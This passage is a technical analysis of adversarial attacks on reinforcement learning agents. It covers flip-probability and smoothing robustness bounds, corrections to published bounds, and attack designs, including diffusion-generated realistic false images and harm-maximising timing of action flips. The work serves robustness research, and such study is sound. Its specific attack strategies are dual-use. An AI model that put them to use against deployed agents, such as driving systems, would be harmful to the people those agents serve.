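Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker can flip the agent's action with probability at most $\beta$ at each step, whatever has happened so far. To bound the damage, we compare a clean run and an attacked run from the same starting state. The total variation distance between the clean and attacked action distributions is at most $\beta$, so we can pair the two action draws to agree with probability at least $1-\beta$. When they agree, we use the same random draw for the environment in both runs, so both agents get the same reward and move to the same next state, and the argument repeats. If steps are counted from 0, the runs are still identical after step $t$ with probability at least $(1-\beta)^{t+1}$.

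After the first flip the two runs may have nothing in common. The worst case is that the clean agent earns 1 at every remaining step and the attacked agent earns 0. Summing over steps gives

$$\text{loss} \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(1-(1-\beta)^{t+1}\big) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\beta}{1-\gamma(1-\beta)} = \frac{\beta}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\beta)\big)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. A flip probability of 0.01 then allows a loss of $0.01/(0.01 \times 0.0199) \approx 50$, about half of that maximum.

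Multiplying later rewards by $\gamma$ has the same effect on the expected return as ending the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. The bound, as a share of the maximum return, is then the probability that a flip occurs before the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the episode lasts 100 steps on average, so for a 1% flip probability per step, this probability is about one half.

Some environments reach the bound exactly. In one example, the right action earns 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while a wrong action earns 0 and moves it to a state where it never earns anything again. An attacker who flips the action with probability 0.01 at each step reduces the return from 100 to about 49.7. If a wrong action instead earns 0 for one step and the agent then carries on as before, the same attacker reduces the return by only $\beta/(1-\gamma) = 1$. Knowing only the flip probability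 therefore leaves the harm uncertain by a factor of about fifty, even without counting environments where flips do no harm or even help.

A limit that holds at every step can allow much less loss than a pooled budget with the same average. In an undiscounted version of the pit with 100 steps, a per-step limit of 0.01 allows an expected loss of at most 37. The pooled budget lets the attacker flip the first action with certainty and do nothing afterwards, which loses all 100. Under the per-step limit, the share of reward that can be lost grows with the number of steps. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, the same limit of 0.01 allows an expected loss of about 901.

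A more informative formula needs the action values. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, use a standard identity for the expected return that a policy $\pi$ loses when an attack turns it into $\pi_\nu$. Written as a sum, it is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^{\pi_\nu}(s) \sum_a \pi_\nu(a \mid s)\,\big(V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big).$$

Here $d^{\pi_\nu}$ is the discounted distribution of the states that the attacked agent visits, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action value in state $s$. An action's advantage is its value minus that average. For a greedy policy, the loss is therefore the flip probability times the value lost by the replacement action, averaged over those states and divided by $1-\gamma$. If the best and worst actions never differ in value by more than $c$, the loss is at most $\beta c/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is 1 for the stumble, where $c=1$,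 and 100 for the pit. For the pit, it is weaker than the first-flip bound because it ignores that an agent already in the pit can lose nothing more.

### The published bounds

Liu and colleagues, whose attacker partly controls another agent, prove that a total variation distance of at most $\beta$ in that agent's behaviour changes the victim's value by at most $2\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The pairing argument works there too, since the victim's situation changes only once the other agent's action does. It always gives a number less than half as large. For $\gamma = 0.99$:

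| Flip probability per step | Loss if a flip costs one reward | First-flip bound | Bound of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 50.3 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 84.0 | 1,000 |

No loss can exceed 100, so the last column is uninformative for flip probabilities of 0.005 and above. Liu and colleagues warn that their bound may not be tight when $\gamma$ is close to 1. They also take it to mean that an attacker needs a sufficiently large budget to do significant damage, unlike in image classification, where tiny perturbations can be enough. But what counts as large depends on the length of the task, and one flip in a hundred actions is already a lot when the agent plans a hundred steps ahead.

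They also bound the shift in the states the agents visit, which bears on whether anyone would notice the attack. In terms of total variation, their limit is $\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.99 for the example above. Pairing gives

$$D_{TV}(d^\pi, d^{\pi_\nu}) \le \frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1-\beta)},$$

which is about 0.50. An attacker who changes one action in a hundred could thus move half of the visiting distribution to states that the clean agent never sees, so rare flips are no guarantee of a stealthy attack.

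*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* has similar bounds for agents that must keep a separate safety cost below a threshold $\kappa$. Each step costs at most $C_m$, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from $s$. If an attack on one observation has flip probability $\beta$, the expected cost rises by at most

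$$2\beta\Big(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Pairing removes the factor of 2. The paper concludes from the $p_s$ term that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. This advice is sensible, but the formula gives it little support. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 99 times $C_m$ and the first is at most $C_m$, so nearly all of the bound comes from what might happen later.

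For an attack on the whole episode, the theorem limits the total cost to

$$\kappa + 2\beta C_m\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With $C_m = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the paper's bound allows the discounted cost to increase by more than 980, although that cost can never exceed 100. The first-flip bound limits the same increase to about 50. The paper calls its bound tight because the allowed increase is zero when there is no attack or the policy is constant, which is a much weaker property than some environment reaching the bound.

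### From distance to flip probability

The safe-learning theorems actually start from a distance budget. They assume that the policy is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its action probabilities change at a limited rate as the observation moves:

$$D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s), \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le L\,\|\tilde s - s\|_p.$$

A distance budget $\varepsilon$ then limits the flip probability to $L\varepsilon$. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two actions and picks the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-8x})$, where $x$ is its observation. This probability changes fastest at $x=0$, at a rate of 2 per unit, so $L=2$, and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.005$ keeps the flip probability at or below 0.01.

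For a greedy policy no finite $L$ works, because the action jumps from one choice to another at the boundary between them and an arbitrarily small shift can cross it. For continuous actions, where nearly every shift counts as a flip, Chen and colleagues prove a bound that measures how far the action moves instead of whether it changes. If the transition probabilities change at a rate of at most $L_P$ with the action, the action changes at a rate of at most $L_\pi$ with the observation, and no coordinate of the observation moves by more than $r_{\max}$, then the total variation distance between the states visited with and without the attack is at most

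$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{L_P\, L_\pi\, r_{\max}}{2}.$$

They note that control tasks often violate the assumption about transitions. In a deterministic simulator, for instance, slightly different torques lead to different next states, and total variation treats those states as completely different however close they are.

Adding random noise to the observation solves the problem for greedy policies. Before each decision the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate and acts on the result. This technique, randomised smoothing, turns even a greedy rule into one whose action probabilities change gradually. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, prove the conversion. The noisy observations form two bell-shaped clouds of the same width, one centred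 on the true state and the other on the perturbed observation, a distance $\varepsilon$ away. A flat boundary halfway between the centres separates the region where each cloud is denser. Each cloud has a share $\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)$ of its probability on its own side, so

$$D_{TV} = \Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big) - \Big(1-\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)\Big) = 2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1.$$

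The action depends only on the noisy observation, so its probabilities can't differ by more than this. The same expression appeared earlier for noise added to the action, but here the noise is added to the observation, and the result holds for any policy, however complicated the network. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), which Li and colleagues build on, gives the formula with $\sigma^2$ and with the 1 inside the brackets. That must be a misprint, since it would give a distance of about 0.32 when there is no perturbation.

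Li and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.05$ for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and $\sigma = 0.2$ for CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. A shift of 0.05 limits the flip probability to 38% in Lunar Lander and 10% in CartPole. To guarantee a flip probability of at most 1%, the shift must stay below about 0.00125 in Lunar Lander and 0.005 in CartPole.

Most observations are much safer than this, because the worst case requires the decision boundary to run exactly halfway between the true and the perturbed observation. If the true observation is instead 0.2 from the boundary and the attacker moves it 0.05 closer, with $\sigma = 0.05$, the action probabilities change by only 0.13 percentage points. These flips are measured relative to the noisy policy. The noise already makes the agent depart from its original greedy choice, and Mu and colleagues found that too much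 noise lowers the reward even without an attack.

The formula uses Euclidean distance, which makes it a poor match for budgets that let every coordinate change. An 84 by 84 pixel image has 7,056 coordinates. If each may change by 1/255 of the brightness range, the Euclidean length of the total change can reach $84/255 \approx 0.33$, and with $\sigma = 0.05$ the limit on the flip probability is 99.9%.

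### Certificates for whole episodes

Chaining the two steps, from distance to flip probability and from flip probability to lost reward, gives a weak guarantee. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and a shift of at most 0.01 at every step, the flip probability is at most 8%, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the first-flip bound allows a loss of 90% of the maximum return.

Li and colleagues get stronger guarantees by limiting the attacker differently. Their budget $\varepsilon$ covers the whole sequence of perturbations, and for the theorem they assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The rest of the episode depends on the attack only through that observation, so the total variation distance between entire clean and attacked episodes is at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$. The same 8% now limits the whole episode. If the return lies between 0 and 100, an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.01$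 can reduce the expected return by at most 8.

To compute the certificate, they run the smoothed agent many times without an attacker and look for the worst distribution of episodes within the permitted distance. This search is a convex optimisation problem with an equivalent form that has only two unknowns. They add a margin for sampling error so the certificate holds with 99% confidence. Their objective also penalises variation in the return, and their $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, not a flip probability.

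The assumption about timing looks like a serious weakness, because a real attacker would wait for a critical moment. Li and colleagues defend it by pointing out that an early perturbation affects everything afterwards, which doesn't really answer the objection. A better defence is a theorem in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. It concerns an attacker who sees the whole history and may divide a total Euclidean budget $B$ among the steps in any way. If the smoothed agent achieves some result, such as a score above a threshold, with probability $p$ when there is no attack, then under attack it does so with probability at least

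$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

In the worst case, this is exactly what the attacker could achieve by using the whole budget on the first coordinate of the first observation, so analyzing that attack is enough to cover all the others. The largest gap between $p$ and this expression is $2\Phi(B/2\sigma)-1$, so the limit Li and colleagues use also holds for an adaptive attacker.

The theorem also guarantees more than a limit on total variation distance does. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time and $B = \sigma$. The total variation distance is 0.38, which alone would guarantee a success rate of only 57%, while the theorem guarantees 74%. The theorem also helps with long attacks. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a hundred shifts of 0.01 have a combined Euclidean length of 0.1, so the total variation distance between clean and attacked episodes is at most 0.68. A bound based only on the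 8% flip probability at each step would allow at least one flip to be nearly certain.

The same paper constructs an environment and a policy that reach this guarantee exactly, so no better one is possible without further assumptions. In its experiments on CartPole and one-round Pong, the guaranteed scores of smoothed agents were higher than what undefended agents scored under an actual attack. A round of Pong lasts about 100 steps, and the certificates did not scale to the full game. The attack did much less damage to the smoothed agents than the certificates allowed, and the experimenters couldn't tell whether the certificates were too cautious or the attack was too weak.

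Li and colleagues compared certificates for policies with different attitudes to risk. In Lunar Lander, strengthening the training penalty on variation raised the guaranteed return up to a strength of 0.7, but the guarantee fell at 0.8. They explain the pattern using the example of a machine whose wear is measured from 0 to 10. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. They argue that the agent then more often makes the same decision despite a false reading. False readings near the lower threshold can still flip the decision, but those flips lose less reward because a lightly worn machine deteriorates slowly and can wait for its repair.

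Mu and colleagues certify against an attacker who may change only a limited number of actions in an episode, which is closer to a pooled flip budget. They apply smoothing to the action, so the agent deliberately departs from its best choice with some probability. This randomness makes episodes with a few changed actions harder to distinguish from episodes without them. In CartPole, more randomness made the policy more robust.

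### Equal distances, unequal effects

These conversions assume that the observation moves in the worst possible direction. Chen and colleagues show how much the direction matters by adding a constant to one observation coordinate at a time for a PPO agent trained on Hopper. The agent scored 3,548 without noise. Each score below is an average over 20 episodes.

| Coordinate | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.4 |
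|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Torso height | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |

Within each column, the three perturbations are the same size under every norm in common use. Yet at 0.4 the agent loses nothing in one case and 88% of its reward in another. The agent is most sensitive to errors in height at 0.2 and 0.3, but to errors in angular velocity at 0.4. The table doesn't show why the agent tolerates a wrong torso angle. The agent may take the same actions anyway, or different ones that do no harm.

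To fix this, they let the permitted shift vary by coordinate and by state. They look for the largest such set of perturbations that keeps the loss of discounted return below a chosen tolerance $\beta$, which is again unrelated to flips.

The identity above is hard to use directly because it depends on $d^{\pi_\nu}$, and nobody knows which states the attacked agent will visit until the attack has happened. Chen and colleagues instead use the states the clean agent visits and add a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, for changing the action probabilities. After further approximations, they get an explicit formula for the permitted shift in each coordinate. This shift is small where the action probabilities are sensitive to the coordinate and where changing the coordinate would affect the agent's advantage.

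They then ran four attacks on four kinds of trained agent and recorded the largest loss. These are the results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner:

| Agent | Return without attack | Loss with distance budget 0.1 | Loss with tolerance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 253.5 | 17.2 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 102.0 | 13.4 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 8.8 | 19.9 |

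The last three were trained with methods meant to make them robust. At a distance of 0.1, the lost reward could range from 1.4 to 253.5, while a tolerance of 20 kept every loss below 20.

Across three robots, four agents and four tolerances, the loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 of 48 cases, and within 125% of it in 41. With a tolerance of 40, the largest losses were 127.7 for ATLA-PPO on Hopper and 128.3 for SA-PPO on Walker2d. The weight $\alpha$ strongly affects the loss and has to be set by hand for each agent and robot. Raising it from 0.0075 to 0.02 would have reduced the loss of 127.7 to 17.7. Without the penalty, the PPO agent on HalfCheetah lost 285.3 instead of 17.2, so it is dangerous to assume that an attacked agent keeps visiting its usual states. Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed the tolerance, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha = 0.15$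 and advantages no larger than 1, the limit is more than three million.

Discounting also obscures some of the damage. On Hopper with a tolerance of 40, the strongest learned attack reduced SA-PPO's discounted return from 256 by about 30 points, which is within the tolerance, but undiscounted reward fell from 3,203 to 1,198.

### What a norm leaves out

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* finds that a false image's distance from the true one is a poor proxy for how convincing or harmful it is. In a driving simulator, an ordinary gradient attack with a budget of 15/255 per pixel adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrians in the image, while the paper's own attack, SHIFT, removes them.

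SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. The attacker trains it on normal play to produce the next frame from the recent ones. During the attack, one signal steers each step towards images that lead the agent to an action with a low value in the true state. Another signal, from a network that recognises unusual images, keeps the result realistic. SHIFT-O generates frames from the true history and might erase a pedestrian. SHIFT-I generates them from the history the agent has been shown, so its false frames can stay consistent with each other, for instance in showing that the car has already passed the crossing.

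The paper describes a good false image by several properties instead of a norm ball. The image should be close to some state that could occur, and the nearest such state should not be the true one. It should also be a possible continuation of what the agent has already seen, and recent observations should stay close to the truth. None of the tested attacks did best on every property. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish abruptly, which a careful observer might notice. SHIFT-I drifts away from reality, so seeing the true state once would expose it.

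The experiments also measured flip rates step by step. The following results are for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, against an agent that uses a diffusion model to clean up its observations:

| Attack | Actions flipped | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 1/255 per pixel | 3.5% | 30.0 |
| Gradient attack, 15/255 per pixel | 3.2% | 29.0 |
| Rotation by one degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
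| SHIFT-O | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 51.4% | 10.6 |

A fifteen-fold increase in the distance budget barely changed the flip rate. Yet SHIFT-O's images were structurally more similar to the true ones than the gradient attack's were at 1/255. A per-pixel limit rules out erasing a small object, which changes few pixels but changes each of them a lot. A higher flip rate also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In the table, rotation flipped more actions than SHIFT-O but did less harm, presumably because it doesn't favor bad actions.

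SHIFT can also attack only a fraction of the steps, choosing those where the best and worst actions differ most in value. In Pong, attacking a quarter of the steps was enough to make an undefended agent lose almost every point. In the shooting game Doom, SHIFT-O reduced the score from 75 to −354 when it attacked every step, but only to 55 when it attacked a quarter. SHIFT-I still reduced the score to −326 at the lower rate. The limit restricts SHIFT-I less than it seems to, because SHIFT-I keeps showing false images between attacks to keep the deception consistent.

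### Using both limits

A flip budget alone does not limit what the false observation looks like. The cliff walker steps forward on every square of the path, so an attacker could show it any of those squares at any time without using the budget. A driving agent might receive a blank picture or a street in another city, as long as it brakes in response and would have braked anyway. A memoryless policy loses no reward from this, but a passenger watching the screen would notice immediately. An agent that remembers earlier observations could make a mistake later because of a picture that was harmless when it appeared.

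An attack budget can combine the two limits by requiring the attacker to choose an observation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true state and keep the flip probability at or below $\beta$. For a smoothed policy, the flip probability is then at most the smaller of $\beta$ and $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$, and the first-flip bound holds with this smaller value. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the distance limit improves the guarantee only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005. Above that, it only keeps the observation plausible, and for images a realism requirement like SHIFT's would do this better than a norm.

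Adding the flip limit also changes the form of the best attack. The safe-learning paper proves that under a distance budget alone, an attacker who wants to maximise cost or reward gains nothing by choosing observations at random. Under a flip limit, an attacker facing a greedy policy can use the allowed flip probability only by randomising.

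## Exact calculation: which perturbed observation each adversary chooses

In a small enough problem, we can find an attacker's best choice exactly by listing the observations it may show and comparing the action probabilities each one produces. We made up all the examples in this section and chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy.

### Neutral and targeted objectives

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, sort the common one-step attacks into four types by what they optimise. Two of these are state-neutral. One type makes the action probabilities under attack, $\pi_\nu$, differ as much as possible from the normal ones:

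$$\max_\nu \; D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The other makes the agent's best action $a^*(s)$ as unlikely as possible:

$$\min_\nu \; \pi_\nu(a^*(s) \mid s).$$

The two objectives are closely related. Total variation distance is the total probability lost by all actions that become less likely, so the best action's probability can't fall by more than that distance. Neither formula contains a reward, an action value or a preferred replacement action.

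A targeted attacker needs at least one of these. It may maximise $\pi_\nu(a^\dagger \mid s)$, the probability of one chosen action. It may want the agent to follow a whole target policy $\pi^\dagger$, as in the model of McMahan and colleagues, and then it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{a_t = \pi^\dagger(s_t)\}\Big].$$

Or it may minimise the expected value of the action taken:

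$$\min_\nu \; \sum_a \pi_\nu(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Other goals fit the same pattern. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, mention an attacker who steers a control system into particular states, makes its output oscillate, or wastes energy. When the goal is to waste energy, the attacker's reward is proportional to the square of the agent's action.

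### Why the neutral attacker is indifferent

Now add a flip-probability budget. The state-neutral attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_\nu \; D_{TV}(\pi, \pi_\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{TV}(\pi, \pi_\nu) \le \beta.$$

The objective and the constraint are the same quantity, so the maximum score is $\beta$, and every attack that uses the full budget achieves it. Such an attack exists whenever some observation has a flip probability $d$ of at least $\beta$. The attacker shows that observation a fraction $\beta/d$ of the time and the true observation otherwise, which scales every change in the action probabilities by $\beta/d$ and makes the overall flip probability exactly $\beta$.

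The harm is a different matter. If action $a$ costs the agent $c(a)$, the attack raises the expected cost by

$$\sum_a \big(\pi_\nu(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, c(a) = \beta\,(\bar c_{\text{gain}} - \bar c_{\text{loss}}),$$

where $\bar c_{\text{gain}}$ is the average cost of the actions that gain probability, weighted by how much they gain, and $\bar c_{\text{loss}}$ is the corresponding average for the actions that lose it. The budget fixes $\beta$, and the neutral objective has no term for the difference in brackets. A targeted attacker who wants to do harm maximises exactly that difference.

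The difference can even be negative. If a sampled policy sometimes makes a dangerous mistake, an observation that prevents the mistake also changes the action probabilities, so it counts as a success under the total variation objective. An attacker who minimises the probability of the best action avoids this problem, because all the probability it shifts comes from the best action, but its objective still doesn't depend on which action gains that probability.

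Sun and colleagues prove a related result for distance budgets, where the attacks that change the action probabilities most can include some that don't minimise the agent's return. But observations in the same ball change the action by different amounts, so the neutral attacker usually has a single best choice under a distance budget, whereas under a flip budget several observations usually tie.

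### One step at the cliff

A cliff walker samples its actions from a stochastic policy. When it observes the true state, it goes forward, left or right with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The penalty is 0 for going forward, 1 for stepping inland and 100 for stepping over the edge. Without an attacker, the expected penalty is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.1$, of which 10 comes from the risk of falling.

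The attacker can show the truth or either of two false observations:

| Observation | Forward | Left | Right | Flip probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10.1 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 40.1 |

With no budget limit, the neutral attacker shows the agent observation A, because A changes the action twice as often as B does. The harm-seeking attacker shows B, which raises the expected cost by 30, compared with only 0.6 for A.

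With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can either show B every time or show A half the time and the true observation otherwise. Showing A half the time gives action probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and an expected cost of 10.4. Both attacks have a flip probability of exactly 0.3, but showing B adds a hundred times as much cost because its flips send the walker over the edge instead of inland.

The attacker can also mix A and B. If it shows A with probability $x$ and B with probability $y$, the flip probability is $0.6x + 0.3y$ and the expected cost is $10.1 + 0.6x + 30y$. At a budget of 0.3, every mixture with $y = 1 - 2x$ uses the whole budget, and its expected cost is $40.1 - 59.4x$ for $x$ between 0 and 0.5. The neutral attacker has no reason to prefer one of these mixtures over another, so in practice its choice would depend on incidental details such as where a search algorithm starts.

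| Flip budget | Expected cost, neutral attacker | Expected cost, harm-seeking attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 to 20.1 | 20.1 |
| 0.3 | 10.4 to 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 0.45 | 10.55 to 25.4 | 40.1 |
| 0.6 or more | 10.7 | 40.1 |

Above 0.3, increasing the budget reduces the maximum harm that the neutral attacker might do. To reach a flip probability of 0.45, it has to show A at least half the time, so it can show B at most half the time. At 0.6, it has to show A every time. The harm-seeking attacker stops at 0.3 and leaves the rest of its budget unused, so a high flip rate can indicate a less harmful attack.

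A targeted attacker isn't necessarily harmful either. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker who wants the walker to step left would show A half the time. This results in a cost of 10.4 and is the least harmful of the neutral attacker's options. An attacker who wants the walker to step right would show B.

Maximising the probability of the worst action is also slightly different from maximising harm. Suppose two more observations both raise the probability of a fall to 0.2, with action probabilities of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). An attacker who considers only the probability of a fall is indifferent between them, although the expected harm is 20.1 for the first and 20.0 for the second. The difference is small here because the other two actions do similar harm. Sun and colleagues use the same construction to prove that an attacker with this objective can miss the strongest attack.

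### Measuring the change with KL divergence

In practice, attackers often replace total variation with the KL divergence, which breaks some of the ties. Suppose the walker's clean probabilities are (0.8, 0.19, 0.01), so it rarely steps over the edge. Moving 0.3 of probability from forward to left gives a KL divergence, measured from the clean policy to the attacked one, of 0.20. Moving the same amount from forward to right gives 0.34. Both have a flip probability of 0.3, but an adversary maximizing KL chooses the move to the right, the action the clean policy almost never takes.

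A well-trained agent usually gives its most harmful actions the lowest probabilities, so a KL objective may favour harmful flips even though it doesn't measure harm. In the original example, the objective doesn't distinguish between left and right, because the clean policy gives both a probability of 0.1.

This might help to explain a result from the defenders' side. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, have the agent estimate which true state lies behind a suspicious observation. One version of the method gives each nearby state $s$ a weight proportional to

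$$\exp\big(D_{KL}(\pi(s) \,\|\, \pi(s_o))\big),$$

where $s_o$ is the observation the agent received. States from which the observation would have changed the action most get the highest weight. They report that KL divergence worked better as a measure of attack strength than Euclidean distance between states, other $f$-divergences or minimum reward. An attacker who minds which flips it causes need not follow this pattern, though. At the cliff, the weights for flip-maximising attacks favour A, while a harm-seeking attacker shows B.

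A cap on KL divergence also caps the flip probability, through Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. Sun and colleagues print the bound as $D_{TV} \le D_{KL}^2$, which must be an error, because observation B violates it. Its KL divergence is about 0.24, so the printed bound would cap its flip probability at 0.06, but the actual flip probability is 0.3. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.34.

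### If the agent acts greedily

If the same walker always takes its most probable action, it goes forward on the true state, and its clean cost falls from 10.1 to 0. Observation A makes it step left every time. Observation B has no effect, because forward is still the most probable action, with probability 0.5. Both attackers now choose A, and at a budget of 0.3 they show it three times in ten, for an expected cost of 0.3.

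To make a greedy walker fall, an attacker needs an observation for which stepping right is the most probable action, such as C, with probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). At a budget of 0.3, the attacker can show C three times in ten, which lowers the walker's expected return by 30. The neutral attacker is again indifferent between A and C, since showing either one always flips the action.

Sun and colleagues' attacker finds observations like C by maximising the gap between the target action's probability and the highest probability among the other actions. A greedy agent takes the target action if this gap is positive. For stepping right, the gap is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ on B and $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ on C. Raising the probability of a fall from 0.1 to 0.4 is therefore very damaging to a sampled policy but harmless to a greedy one.

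An attack tuned against one kind of agent may therefore look weak against the other. An experimenter who computes B from a network's action probabilities but runs the network greedily would measure no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the agent is robust.

### Ten decisions and one flip

Over an episode, the attacker also chooses when to cause flips. Suppose a greedy agent makes ten decisions that don't affect each other, each with one correct action and two wrong ones. The correct action loses no reward. Each wrong action loses 1, except for one in the tenth decision, which loses 100. The attacker can induce any action, and its budget is one expected flip per episode, or an average flip probability of 0.1 per decision.

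| How the attacker spends the budget | Cheapest replacement | Random replacement | Worst replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip probability 0.1 at every decision | 1 | 5.95 | 10.9 |
| One certain flip at the tenth decision | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |

If the adversary spreads its budget evenly and picks replacements at random, the first nine decisions contribute $9 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9$ and the tenth contributes $0.1 \times (100+1)/2 = 5.05$, for a total of 5.95. If it picks the worst replacement instead, the tenth decision contributes 10 and the total rises to 10.9. If it also saves its whole budget for the tenth decision, the total rises to 100.

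In this example, timing matters more than the choice of replacement. Picking the worst action instead of a random one roughly doubles the harm, while moving the budget to the tenth decision multiplies it by about nine. These proportions would change if several decisions were dangerous or if there were more wrong actions. With ten wrong actions at the tenth decision, only one of them dangerous, a random replacement would cause an average harm of 10.9, so the choice of replacement would matter about as much as the timing.

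A limit of 0.1 at every decision rules out the whole bottom row and keeps the expected cost at or below 10.9. The pooled budget allows every entry in the table. Each entry uses one expected flip, so a neutral attacker who counts flips over the whole episode scores them all equally. The attacker is now indifferent to the timing as well as the replacement, and the expected cost can be anything from 1 to 100.

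For separate decisions like these, a harm-seeking attacker can rank the decisions by the harm their worst flip causes and use its budget from the top down. With a budget of half a flip, it attacks the tenth decision half the time and causes an expected harm of 50. With three flips, it causes $100 + 1 + 1 = 102$, so the second and third flips add very little.

### When a flip changes what comes next

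The ranking rule depends on the decisions being separate, but in most tasks an action affects which states the agent visits later. This undermines the ranking in two ways.

One problem is that the clean policy's action values assume that nobody attacks the agent later. This example uses the structure of a proof by Sun and colleagues. At a fork, the agent takes a bridge with probability 0.8 or a road with probability 0.2. The road always earns 7.5. On the bridge, the agent crosses and earns 10 with probability 0.9; otherwise it falls and earns nothing. Without an attack, the bridge is therefore worth 9, more than the road.

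Suppose the attacker may change the action with probability 0.2 at each step and can shift the agent's probabilities either way. On the bridge it lowers the chance of crossing to 0.7, so the bridge is now worth only 7. If the attacker ranks actions by their clean values, it pushes the agent towards the road at the fork, and the agent's expected reward is

$$0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 7.5 = 7.2.$$

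If the adversary instead makes the agent take the bridge every time, the expected reward is 7, compared with 7.1 if it leaves the fork alone. Pushing the agent towards the road helps the agent, because some episodes then avoid the attack on the bridge.

Russo and Proutiere state the correction exactly. When the attacker follows a rule $\chi$ and wants to minimise the agent's return, the value to the attacker of showing $\tilde s$ in state $s$ is

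$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, Q^{\pi \circ \chi}(s,a),$$

where $\pi \circ \chi$ is the agent's policy under attack. The relevant action values are those of the attacked agent. At the fork they are 7 for the bridge and 7.5 for the road, the reverse of the clean order. Russo and Proutiere therefore regard attacks based on the clean policy as a first-order approximation to the best attack.

With a fixed limit at each step, the attacker can calculate these values by working backwards from the end of the episode, as in the bridge example. A pooled budget makes this harder, because whether a flip is worthwhile depends on where else the attacker could have used that part of the budget.

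The other problem is that a flip that does little damage can lead to a state where a much more damaging one is possible. Suppose a greedy walker starts at a junction and normally takes a valley road with two decisions, where each wrong action reduces the return by 10. A wrong action at the junction reduces the return by only 1, because the route is longer, but it puts the walker on a cliff path with one decision, where a wrong action reduces the return by 100. The attacker's budget is again one expected flip per episode.

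Among the states that the clean agent visits, the valley decisions rank highest, and one flip there lowers the return by 10. Among all states, the cliff path ranks highest, but an attacker that saves its flip for the cliff path never gets to use it. The junction ranks last in both cases, even though it makes the flip on the cliff path possible.

The best attack is to flip the action at the junction half the time and then always flip it on the cliff path. This uses $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ expected flip and causes an expected loss of $0.5 \times (1 + 100) = 50.5$, about five times as much as the best attack in the valley. A hard cap of one flip per episode would rule out this combination and reduce the maximum loss back to 10.

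### A linear program for the pooled budget

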